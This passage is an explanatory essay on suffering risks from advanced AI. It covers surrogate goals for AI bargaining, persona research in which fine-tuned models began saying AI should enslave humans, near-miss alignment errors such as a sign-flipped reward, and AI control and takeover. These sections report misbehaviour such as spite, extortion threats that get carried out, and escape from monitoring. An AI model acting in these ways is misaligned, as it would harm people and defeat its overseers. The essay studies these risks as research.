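Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 5 million to 1% takes a factor of about 50,000, or roughly five independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten. Starting from 10^-15 would take 13 such pieces, and starting from 10^-100 would take 98. Strong evidence can sometimes overcome a very low starting probability. For example, a newspaper report is enough to show that a particular lottery ticket won, even if its chance of winning was one in ten million, because the newspaper can check the result. Nobody can check claims about the far future in this way.

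Experiments on present AI systems could inform estimates for some of the intermediate steps. If researchers found that systems trained by punishment develop internal states that work much like pain, and that the systems perform worse without them, this would support the worry that useful digital workers will suffer. If researchers could remove those states without hurting performance, the worry would be weaker. Neither result would prove that the systems feel anything. Researchers could also test whether AI agents in simulated negotiations carry out threats after the other side has refused to give in. A system that did so might only be imitating stories about extortion, but a consistent pattern across differently trained systems would be harder to dismiss.

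Historical precedents would be more informative if people chose them before looking at how they turned out. Historians could list the technologies that gave people more power over animals, or over other people who couldn't resist, and record how often treatment got worse and how long any reform took. Cell-grown meat may directly test the argument that technology makes cruelty unnecessary. The argument will look much weaker if this meat becomes cheaper than meat from factory farms and people keep the farms anyway, and stronger if the farms close.

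Formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, a model of bargaining might show that perfectly rational agents sometimes carry out threats when neither can verify what the other has committed to. The wider the range of conditions under which this happens, the more reason there would be to take conflict between AI systems seriously. But the model couldn't show whether real AI systems will meet those conditions.

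The scale and duration of the suffering are the hardest parts to study, because no experiment comes close to reproducing either. The best available evidence may concern lock-in, the possibility that a mistake becomes permanent. If developers found that they could reliably change the goals of highly capable AI systems, even when the systems had reasons to resist, lock-in would be less likely. Repeated failures to change those goals would make a very long-lasting s-risk more credible, though they would not show that the goals involve suffering.

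## Is there anything useful to do about the risk now?

Someone can believe that astronomical suffering is fairly likely and still see no point in working on it. If nothing people do today would change the outcome, the problem's tractability is close to zero, however much suffering is at stake.

### Reasons to expect wasted effort

The simplest objection is that nobody knows where to start. Someone worried about pandemics can stockpile masks or tighten laboratory rules, but there is no comparable list of measures for preventing a galaxy of suffering digital minds. People who work on the problem partly agree. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so it is hard to work backwards from the goal to a task for this year. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* offers many ideas for improving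 the long-run future, but warns that a good number of them will probably turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

Another worry is that the effects won't last. If a reform has a 5% chance of being undone each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and many s-risk scenarios are much further off than that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide replies that lock-in may come first, in which case the reform only has to last until then. If lock-in is ten years away, the same reform has about a 60% chance of surviving. But someone still has to work out beforehand which locked-in states are more prone to suffering, and the guide accepts that this may be very hard.

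Dickens raises a different objection in the 2020 essay on disappointing futures. If the future does not turn out extremely well, the future people who wanted it to must have been unable to make that happen. They will probably know more than anyone does now, so it is unclear why people today should expect to succeed where they fail. Dickens finds this a strong argument and thinks it favours investing money now for later altruists to spend.

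Dickens also gives three replies. The first is that civilisation may get harder to steer as it grows. This favours acting now only if the difficulty grows faster than invested money. At a 5% return, savings grow about 2.7-fold in twenty years. If steering becomes four times as hard over the same period, the money will achieve less than it would today.

The second reply is that work done now may have an unusually large effect, for example because some set of values is about to be locked in. Dickens's last reply is that the argument also counts against extinction-focused work. If the risk of extinction stays high for a long time, or if efforts to reduce it only help for a few decades, preventing extinction now is worth less too. This reply weakens the case for both kinds of work, so it helps s-risk work only by comparison. Dickens gives a 1 in 3 chance that a little extra work on disappointing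 futures does more good than the same amount on existential risk.

Dickens was not writing about s-risks specifically, and the objection is weaker against some of them. After an AI takeover or under a permanent dictatorship, the people who want a better outcome will be dead or powerless, so their failure would be little evidence of how hard prevention had been earlier. The objection is stronger against slow neglect. If a free and wealthy civilisation has a million years to help wild animals on other planets and never does, it is hard to see what anyone in the 2020s could have done about it.

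### Redirecting threats

The most developed proposal addresses extortion between AI systems. In 2017 Tobias Baumann suggested giving an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that gives extortionists something harmless to threaten.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates this with a business dispute. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Bob has an AI agent that makes his decisions, and he tells it to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and works just as often, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed.

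To see who benefits, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, that the adverts would do $500 of damage, and that Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time.

| | Alice, either threat | Bob, if she threatens adverts | Bob, if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (60%) | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Agent refuses (40%) | −$100 | −$500 | $0 |
| **Average** | **+$80** | **−$320** | **−$120** |

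Bob's average loss falls by $200 and Alice loses nothing. But both threats earn her $80, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob can solve this by making the agent slightly more willing to give in to threats of burning. If it gives in 61% of the time, those threats earn Alice $83 on average and cost Bob $122.

Bob may be tempted to have his agent ignore such threats, since burnt money doesn't hurt him. Alice would then go back to the adverts. The arrangement works only if the agent keeps giving in and Alice can tell that it will.

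In an s-risk scenario, torturing digital minds would correspond to the adverts, and the harmless alternative might be for the extortionist to destroy some of its own fuel. Extortion would still benefit the extortionist, but no minds would suffer when it failed.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show why this matters with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and crash if both dare. A player who expects the other to swerve would be worse off agreeing to a coin toss over who swerves, even though the toss seems fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld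 instead have the players commit to a replacement game with better payoffs.

| | Original game | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the strategic structure, so the players should make the same choices as before, whatever those were, and neither can end up worse off. The extra value comes from another move that the second player has in this version, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Normally the second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for them. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff from any other outcome, so they can commit in advance to using that move and sharing the proceeds. For example, if the first dares and the second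 swerves in the replacement game, the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 in return. If both dare, they hold a lottery that ends in the original crash five times in twelve, so the deal makes a crash less likely but still possible.

To find out how often such deals exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because players could now argue over who pays whom. Because the games had random payoffs, the results don't show how often real AI systems in conflict could find such a deal.

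### Do surrogate goals work in practice?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave like Bob's agent. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

Simply explaining surrogate goals to the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small set of examples) worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

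An agent that always cared about burnt money might waste resources, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore added 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The experiments show that a model can treat a harmful threat and a harmless one alike, which is half of the mechanism. They don't show the other half, that an extortionist would switch to the harmless threat, because no opponent was choosing between the two. The agent could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also retaliate or bring in a third party. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also far behind current ones.

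Even if the method works, AI systems may not need help to discover it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, and that the main danger is people or early AIs ruling them out by mistake. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before finding out that the other has done the same. Or developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The more likely AIs are to use these methods anyway, the less research can achieve. If the chance were 90%, research could make a difference only in the other 10% of cases.

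An AI might also have good reason to refuse to take part, because the other side may demand more if conflict becomes less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can condition their decisions on each other's inner workings, and describes strategies for renegotiating when bargaining fails. It shows that under some conditions every agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. But the result assumes that agents commit simultaneously and can verify exactly what the others would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni's agenda treats relaxing these assumptions as an open problem.

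The agenda also includes planned tests of current models, starting with ordinary chats and moving on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. These tests can measure how often agents make irreversible commitments without considering safer options. They can't measure suffering, and a negotiation that breaks down in a test may harm nobody.

### Preventing malicious AI personas

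An AI indifferent to people might kill them, but a spiteful or sadistic one could do worse. In its other main research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk studies how language models come to have such traits. It treats a persona as a collection of traits that tend to occur together, so training a model to show one may bring out the others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* considered work on AI personas, the behaviour of groups of AI systems, and the use of AI for strategy research. The organisation partly wanted to build expertise and a reputation that would help it work with leading AI companies. It chose personas, the area where it now has the most results.

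Several of them appear in *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and found that they also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The models gave misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

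Daniel Tan and colleagues found a partial remedy, called inoculation prompting. In a simple test, they trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already made the model answer in Spanish, so training put less pressure on it to change its general habits. The same method reduced the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training.

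One side effect, however, is that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. In 2026 Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by training on some clearly safe examples under different prompts.

Like the surrogate-goal experiments, these studies show effects on the behaviour of real models. They are weaker evidence about astronomical suffering, because a model that says AI should enslave people may have no stable goal of harming anyone, and future systems may acquire their goals in other ways. The most relevant experiments would be on spite itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research into whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful, but the results were still unpublished.

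In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argue for this agenda partly because training signals are often faulty and human overseers may miss bad behaviour. Mainstream AI safety researchers share this worry, and OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on some of the work. This makes companies more likely to use the results, but it is unclear how much of this would have happened if nobody had worried about s-risks.

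### Keeping malevolent people from power

A cruel person with a perfectly obedient AI would be as dangerous as a cruel AI. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues for keeping people with strongly sadistic, psychopathic or narcissistic traits out of powerful positions. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were directly involved in several of history's worst atrocities and seem to have enjoyed cruelty. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing particular victims.

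Such cases suggest that a leader's personality matters, but Althaus and Baumann acknowledge other explanations. Political instability or extremist ideology may have caused more of the damage, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war and the collapse of public trust, "fairly weak".

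One of their main proposals is a test for malevolence that people can't cheat. Questionnaires are easy to lie on. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans that show whether someone feels pleasure at seeing another person in pain might be harder to fool. Such a test would require a lot of new science, and researchers would have trouble developing it because most of the psychopaths they study are in prison, while the most dangerous people probably have enough self-control to avoid being caught.

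Even a good test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates for high office are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 95% of dangerous people and 95% of everyone else. It would flag 19 of the dangerous candidates and 49 of the harmless ones, so almost three quarters of the people it flagged would be harmless. A government could also use a test like this to discredit its opponents.

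Althaus and Baumann think democracies probably select for more benevolent leaders, and that checks and balances make it harder for one person to do unlimited harm, but many people already work on these political safeguards. AI companies have more specific opportunities to reduce the risk. Some plans for aligning AI rely on feedback from one person or a small group, so who gives it would matter a great deal. Companies could also improve their security and make sure no executive can secretly take control of a powerful system.

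The mechanism is plausible. No reliable test for sadism exists yet, but limits on individual power would be useful even if nobody could identify a sadist. 80,000 Hours says in *Risks from malevolent actors* that working on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in this area than in its top priorities.

### Protecting digital minds

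Surrogate goals and tests for sadism would do little for digital minds that suffer because nobody cares about them. Laws or company policies could help more directly, for example by requiring developers to look for signs of distress or limiting how many copies they make of a system that might be able to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide suggests a broader approach of promoting moral concern for more kinds of beings and norms against risking immense suffering.

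The case for doing this early is that reform gets harder once an industry depends on the practice that needs reforming, as with factory farming. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to multiply very quickly once the first one existed, so there might be only a few years when reform is easy. If contented digital workers cost almost the same as miserable ones, even a weak rule could make a large difference.

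The trouble is that no one can measure whether a computer system suffers. A company could satisfy a rule about signs of distress by training its models not to show any, which might change nothing about how they feel. For the same reason, it would be hard to prove that a protection had worked. And a rule that binds today's companies would have to survive long enough to shape a civilisation spread over many stars. There is a plausible mechanism for helping the first digital minds, if they can suffer, but the idea that early rules would protect the trillions that might come later is closer to a hope. (Greater concern for digital minds might also lead people to create more of them, some with miserable lives.)

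### International cooperation

Developers racing to build the most powerful AI have little reason to spend time on precautions against rare disasters, because such precautions don't make their systems better at everyday tasks. Competing projects may also produce AI systems with incompatible ways of bargaining and no way to check one another's promises. The beginner's guide argues that coordination between developers could reduce both problems. Countries could also coordinate, for instance by agreeing on how AI systems can verify one another's commitments.

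Some cooperation already exists. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), Singapore held its second international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026 to help safety research keep up with AI's capabilities. The document lists people from Fudan University, Huawei and the Japan AI Safety Institute. This shows that researchers from rival countries can discuss AI safety together, but a meeting about research doesn't bind anyone, and this one was not about suffering. Binding agreements could plausibly make conflict between AI systems less likely, but it is only a hope that meetings like this will lead to such agreements and that the agreements will last.

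### What difference do shorter timelines make?

Many forecasters now expect very capable AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. If that AI also locks in the world's values or rulers, the effects of present efforts have less time to fade before then. Saving money for later altruists to spend also makes less sense, but there is less time to finish any work started now.

The earlier example of a reform with a 5% chance of disappearing each year shows both effects. Suppose the reform takes ten years to put in place. If lock-in comes in five years, the reform is too late. If lock-in comes in 20 years, the reform has a 60% chance of lasting the remaining ten. If lock-in comes in 100 years, the chance is about 1%. A reform that takes only two years would have an 86% chance of lasting until lock-in in year five.

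Short timelines therefore favour quick projects over slow ones. Developing a brain-based test for malevolence could easily take decades, as could changing how most people think about digital minds. Persona research can produce results within months, and those results are more likely to apply if the AI systems that matter most resemble today's. Work on safe Pareto improvements falls in between. A company could quickly remove a rule that might prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal, but the theory still has large gaps. DiGiovanni hopes to use AI assistants for some of that research, though in April 2026 the agenda described the models then available as mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

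## Can anyone tell whether an intervention would reduce suffering or add to it?

An attempt to reduce s-risks could backfire and make astronomical suffering more likely, which would be worse than wasting money on a project that achieves nothing. Several proposals have an obvious way of backfiring. For example, a dictator could use a test for sadism to discredit rivals. Judging whether a proposal would do more good than harm requires weighing such side effects against its benefits, which may not be possible.

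### Simple and complex cluelessness

Even trivial acts have enormous unintended effects. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child goes on to do is partly a result of the help. Such effects don't fade with time, and they probably don't balance out. If 10,000 effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the total will on average be about 80 effects away from zero, and this gap grows with the number of effects.

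Greaves considers this kind of cluelessness harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do the same for exactly parallel reasons. So the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that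 the problem is worse than Greaves believes. On Greaves's distinction, interventions against s-risks are clearly a case of complex cluelessness.

One response is to settle on a best guess and maximise expected value as usual. Another is to admit that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) combines such ranges with the maximality rule, on which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on *every* probability assignment the evidence allows. If which option has the higher expected value depends on the assignment, neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.

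The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant one wish to a seriously ill child. But a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could matter more than either benefit, and nobody knows which donation would change it for the better. So Mogensen argues that, under the maximality rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer donating to the Against Malaria Foundation.

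Mogensen acknowledges that maximality also has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at between 10% and 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, yet maximality permits turning down each in turn. Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule maximality out, and is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right anyway.

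### A worked example

A campaign for the welfare of digital minds might make companies less likely to neglect minds that suffer. But DiGiovanni points out in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that it might also win people's sympathy for misaligned AIs and so help them take over. Suppose the campaign lowers the chance of a catastrophe from neglect by 1 to 3 percentage points and raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe after a takeover by 0 to 4 points. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that at most one of the two catastrophes can happen, so the changes can be added together.

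| | Neglect | Takeover | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 3 points lower | No change | 3 points lower |
| Middle of both ranges | 2 points lower | 2 points higher | No change |
| Worst case | 1 point lower | 4 points higher | 3 points higher |

The maximality rule doesn't settle whether to run this campaign. The two options aren't tied, because a small improvement to the campaign would break a tie. If the organisers found a way to cut the risk of neglect by another half a point, the result would range from 3.5 points better than doing nothing to 2.5 points worse, so the rule still wouldn't settle the choice. But the improved campaign would beat the original on every assignment, provided that the change had no other effects. People can therefore know that one way of campaigning is better than another without knowing whether to campaign at all.

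Better evidence could also settle the matter. If research showed that the campaign raised the takeover risk by no more than 0.9 points, even the worst case would be a slight improvement. Someone willing to act on best guesses would need much weaker evidence. If the takeover range were 0 to 3 points and every value in both ranges were equally likely, the campaign would lower the total risk by half a point on average, so this person would go ahead. The maximality rule would still give no answer, because the worst case would be 2 points worse than doing nothing.

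### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The example assumes that someone has listed everything that matters, which DiGiovanni argues nobody can do. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people know others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over," for instance, could mean a galaxy full of paperclips or one in which the AI leaves 1% of the galaxy to humans. DiGiovanni calls this condition unawareness.

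If the campaigners discover a new way their work could backfire, such as the one about sympathy for AIs, they should presumably become more pessimistic about the effects they haven't discovered yet. It is unclear how much more pessimistic, because that depends on how people come across such ideas, and that process is probably biased. For instance, people who like taking action may more easily think of reasons why action helps.

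DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. In an illustrative model, work on AI control might change the chance that rogue AIs lock in their values and settle space. It might lower that chance by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point, perhaps because AI companies become complacent. It might also lower the combined chance of all the outcomes the model doesn't name by up to 2.1 points, or raise it by up to 2.6. DiGiovanni says these figures are made up, but argues that more precise ones would be even more arbitrary.

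That is a fair answer to someone who wants a single number, but it doesn't show that the ranges have to be wide enough to include harm. Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that they do. They don't think any reasonable range includes a probability that would mean work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni restates the argument in three premises. The first is that to prefer one act for its total consequences, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value. The second is that a person whose grasp of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason. The third is that everyone's grasp of the consequences across the cosmos is too coarse. DiGiovanni holds that people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion,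 and so doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

### Replies to the argument from unawareness

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the judges had not significantly changed their minds and did not award a special prize of up to $50,000. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, who had all helped develop the case for cluelessness, so their verdict is weak evidence that the critics failed.

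A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the effects isn't evidence that they balance exactly, and that any balance would disappear as soon as someone discovered a new consideration.

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats the problem as one of fragile beliefs, meaning best guesses that could change a great deal with more information. People can still act on fragile guesses if those guesses are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that they are on this subject. Nobody has ever checked a prediction about an act's total effects on the far future, as forecasters can with predictions about next year's elections.

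Richard Ngo objects that people are unaware of a lot in ordinary life too, and nobody thinks this leaves them clueless about what to have for lunch. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, because in ordinary life people understand roughly how things work and have often succeeded before, whereas effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparent benefit into a harm.

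The most constructive reply comes from Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Imagine an act that will at worst add a nanosecond of torture and at best prevent an enormous amount of it. The maximality rule gives no verdict, which Vinding finds absurd. Vinding argues that one option can be better than another *to a degree*, and offers a simple measure for comparing an act with doing nothing when its effects might be good or bad:

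degree of betterness = midpoint of the range ÷ half the width of the range

This score runs from −1 (fully worse) to 1 (fully better). The campaign for digital minds has a range from 3 points worse to 3 points better, so its midpoint and score are both zero. If it could raise the takeover risk by at most 2 points instead of 4, the range would run from 1 point worse to 3 points better. Dividing the midpoint, 1, by half the width, 2, would give a score of 0.5, a moderate reason to go ahead.

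One judge objected that when a version of this measure is used to compare any two options, adding the same background event to both can reverse their ranking. DiGiovanni's objection is more worrying for s-risk work. If the ends of the range are too vague for anyone to say which is further from zero, the score could have either sign. Vinding thinks the evidence favours some strategies, especially building the knowledge and resources to act on whatever people learn later. DiGiovanni expects even these strategies to have large side effects.

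Other replies, such as *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, set aside the consequences that people are clueless about. Philosophers call a more formal version of this bracketing. It may be a sensible way to choose between charities, but it doesn't help s-risk work much, because most of the benefits that s-risk researchers hope for are in the distant future, which bracketing is likely to exclude. DiGiovanni thinks people who accept bracketing should arguably work on problems with nearer-term effects.

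Vinding is right that the maximality rule gives too much weight to a tiny chance of slight harm. But even a more forgiving rule requires some reason to think that an intervention's benefits are larger or more likely than its harms. There is a specific argument that this may not be true of AI alignment, a major intervention.

### Near misses

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that a "near miss", in which an AI's goals are almost right, could be worse than not trying to get them right. An AI with nearly human values might create vast numbers of minds that resemble people or animals, and a small mistake in its values could make their lives terrible. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no particular reason to create such minds.

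In an example called SignFlip, an AI has a perfect formula for everything people value, but an error turns a plus into a minus, so the AI minimises what it should have maximised. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign saw a fraudulent email to the campaign's chairman and meant to call it "illegitimate", but typed "legitimate". This helped hackers get into the chairman's account, whereas typing gibberish would have done no harm.

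In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands happiness and produces minds with depression, anxiety or other severe mental illnesses. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

Near misses can also make it harmful to spread good values. If people persuade an AI's designers to care about insects, a SignFlip AI will torment insects as well as people. Something similar could happen with MisconfiguredMinds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's would then consider a future filled with simulated cows 2.8 times as bad as one filled with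 simulated people.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation, which assumes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Opposition to suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while a SignFlip AI would create the maximum. On these numbers, opposition to suffering does more harm than good if it has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to SignFlip. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that people should stop caring about suffering. The added risk also depends on what values the AI would otherwise have had. Reversing classical utilitarianism leads to the same worst outcome as reversing negative utilitarianism, so giving suffering extra weight in a classical utilitarian AI would make SignFlip no worse.

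The risk of a near miss would be close to zero if nobody did any alignment research and zero if alignment worked perfectly, so it peaks somewhere in between. To use invented numbers, suppose developers have a 40% chance of getting an AI's values close to human values, and 10% of close attempts are disastrous near misses. The risk is then 4%. If more research raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second only to 8%, the risk rises to 4.8%. If later research brings the figures to 95% and 2%, the risk falls to 1.9%. Nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on, so nobody knows whether more alignment research would raise or lower the risk.

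### How worrying are near misses?

Tomasik does not think it is obvious that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall than other AIs. A near-miss AI might at least understand that torture is bad, whereas a paperclip AI could simulate creatures in agony for its research without any inhibition. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind sentient and so create few minds that can feel anything. Perfect alignment also has risks. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in society's moral failings, such as the treatment of farmed animals.

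Developers don't write human values into today's language models as a formula, which makes a literal SignFlip harder to imagine. But they do train models on reward scores, and a reversed score would push a model in the wrong direction. Training on insecure code also made some models say that AI should enslave humans, which shows that a small change in training can turn a helpful model hostile. Mistakes this blatant are the easiest to notice in testing, however. A subtle misunderstanding of happiness might pass every test until the AI had the power to act on it, so MisconfiguredMinds seems more likely than SignFlip, though less terrible.

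Some safeguards are ordinary engineering, such as using computer memory that corrects random errors, or having independent teams each specify an AI's goals and compare the results. A more ambitious principle, "separation from hyperexistential risk", is to choose designs that no small error could turn into an AI that creates fates worse than death. For example, an AI that performs a narrow task without a detailed model of human values has no such model for an error to reverse. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that there is reason for optimism because avoiding a set of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good one.

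These safeguards can conflict. Leaving out concern for suffering protects against SignFlip, but an AI without that concern may cause suffering through indifference. Tomasik notes that an AI that cared only about happiness would be safest in SignFlip, while in MisconfiguredMinds the safest AI would care only about suffering, because it wouldn't try to fill the universe with happy minds. Tomasik still thinks that people worried about near misses can probably do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research in general.

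### The danger of drawing attention

People who want to prevent s-risks have to describe them, and this creates an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. A sadist might learn of a cruelty they had never considered, or an extortionist might learn which threats frighten altruists most. Vinding chose not to describe the worst strategies when discussing which ones seem best and worst.

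AI systems may also learn from such descriptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) mentions research into whether accounts of bad behaviour in a model's training data make the model behave worse. If they do, detailed stories about spiteful AI could make spiteful AI more likely.

General discussion probably adds little danger, since *Black Mirror* has already shown a mass audience how to torment a digital copy of a person. Specific designs and tactics could add much more. Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't correct errors in research they never see, and companies can't guard against a failure nobody has explained to them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general mechanism and the defence but withhold details that only an attacker would need, though researchers will sometimes disagree about which details those are.

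### Strategic readiness

In February 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk made the danger of backfiring a separate research topic, which it called "strategic readiness". The goal was to understand when and how interventions *robustly* reduce s-risk, meaning that the benefit doesn't depend on one fragile set of assumptions. It planned to study this through scenario planning, modelling the effects of interventions, and "nearcasting", which means working out what to do if powerful AI arrives soon and resembles today's systems.

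The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted tools for deciding which interventions to use and when, partly because it believes many intuitive ones backfire. In its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asks whether its own work on AI personas and safe Pareto improvements will reduce s-risks or could make things worse.

If a company gives its AI agent a surrogate goal before extortionists can verify it, the agent may become easier to exploit without any benefit, though the same step could be useful later. Persona research has a different problem, because a method for finding out which training makes models spiteful would also help someone who wanted a spiteful model.

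DiGiovanni separates two conditions that an intervention must meet. Its goal must be worth achieving. If the goal is less spite in AI systems, for example, then less spite must make the future better. The intervention must also achieve its goal without doing greater harm elsewhere. Experiments and scenario planning can provide evidence about the second condition, at least for side effects that someone has thought of. They can't do much about unawareness, because planners can include only the scenarios they think of.

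The organisation planned to hire one researcher for strategic readiness in 2026, compared with up to three for persona experiments. By August 2026, in a summary of its work, it listed only personas and safe Pareto improvements as research agendas, and called the latter "unusually robust". They are robust in one respect, since all the parties to a negotiation gain, but digital minds that are not parties to it are not guaranteed to benefit.

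### Does extinction-focused work escape the problem?

The argument from unawareness also applies to extinction-focused work, since DiGiovanni's main example, AI control, is work against AI takeover. Mogensen doubts that efforts to prevent extinction from AI or engineered diseases are the better choice under the maximality rule, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. DiGiovanni notes that several writers think the objection does not defeat the case for this work, but wants them to explain why much more carefully. Near misses add a further difficulty, since the alignment research that makes a takeover less likely might also make astronomical suffering more likely.

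Extinction-focused work does have one advantage, because researchers can test more of its early steps. They can check whether a monitoring system catches an AI that tries to escape, and if humanity survives to 2050, people will know that it did. No similar observation would show that an intervention had made astronomical suffering in the distant future less likely.

But this is evidence that the work helps people survive, not that their survival makes the far future better. Believing the second claim requires a best guess about what humanity's descendants will do over millions of years. Anyone who relies on that guess can't dismiss s-risk work merely because it also relies on guesses about the far future. They would have to argue that the guesses behind s-risk work are worse.

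## Is the work as neglected as its advocates say?

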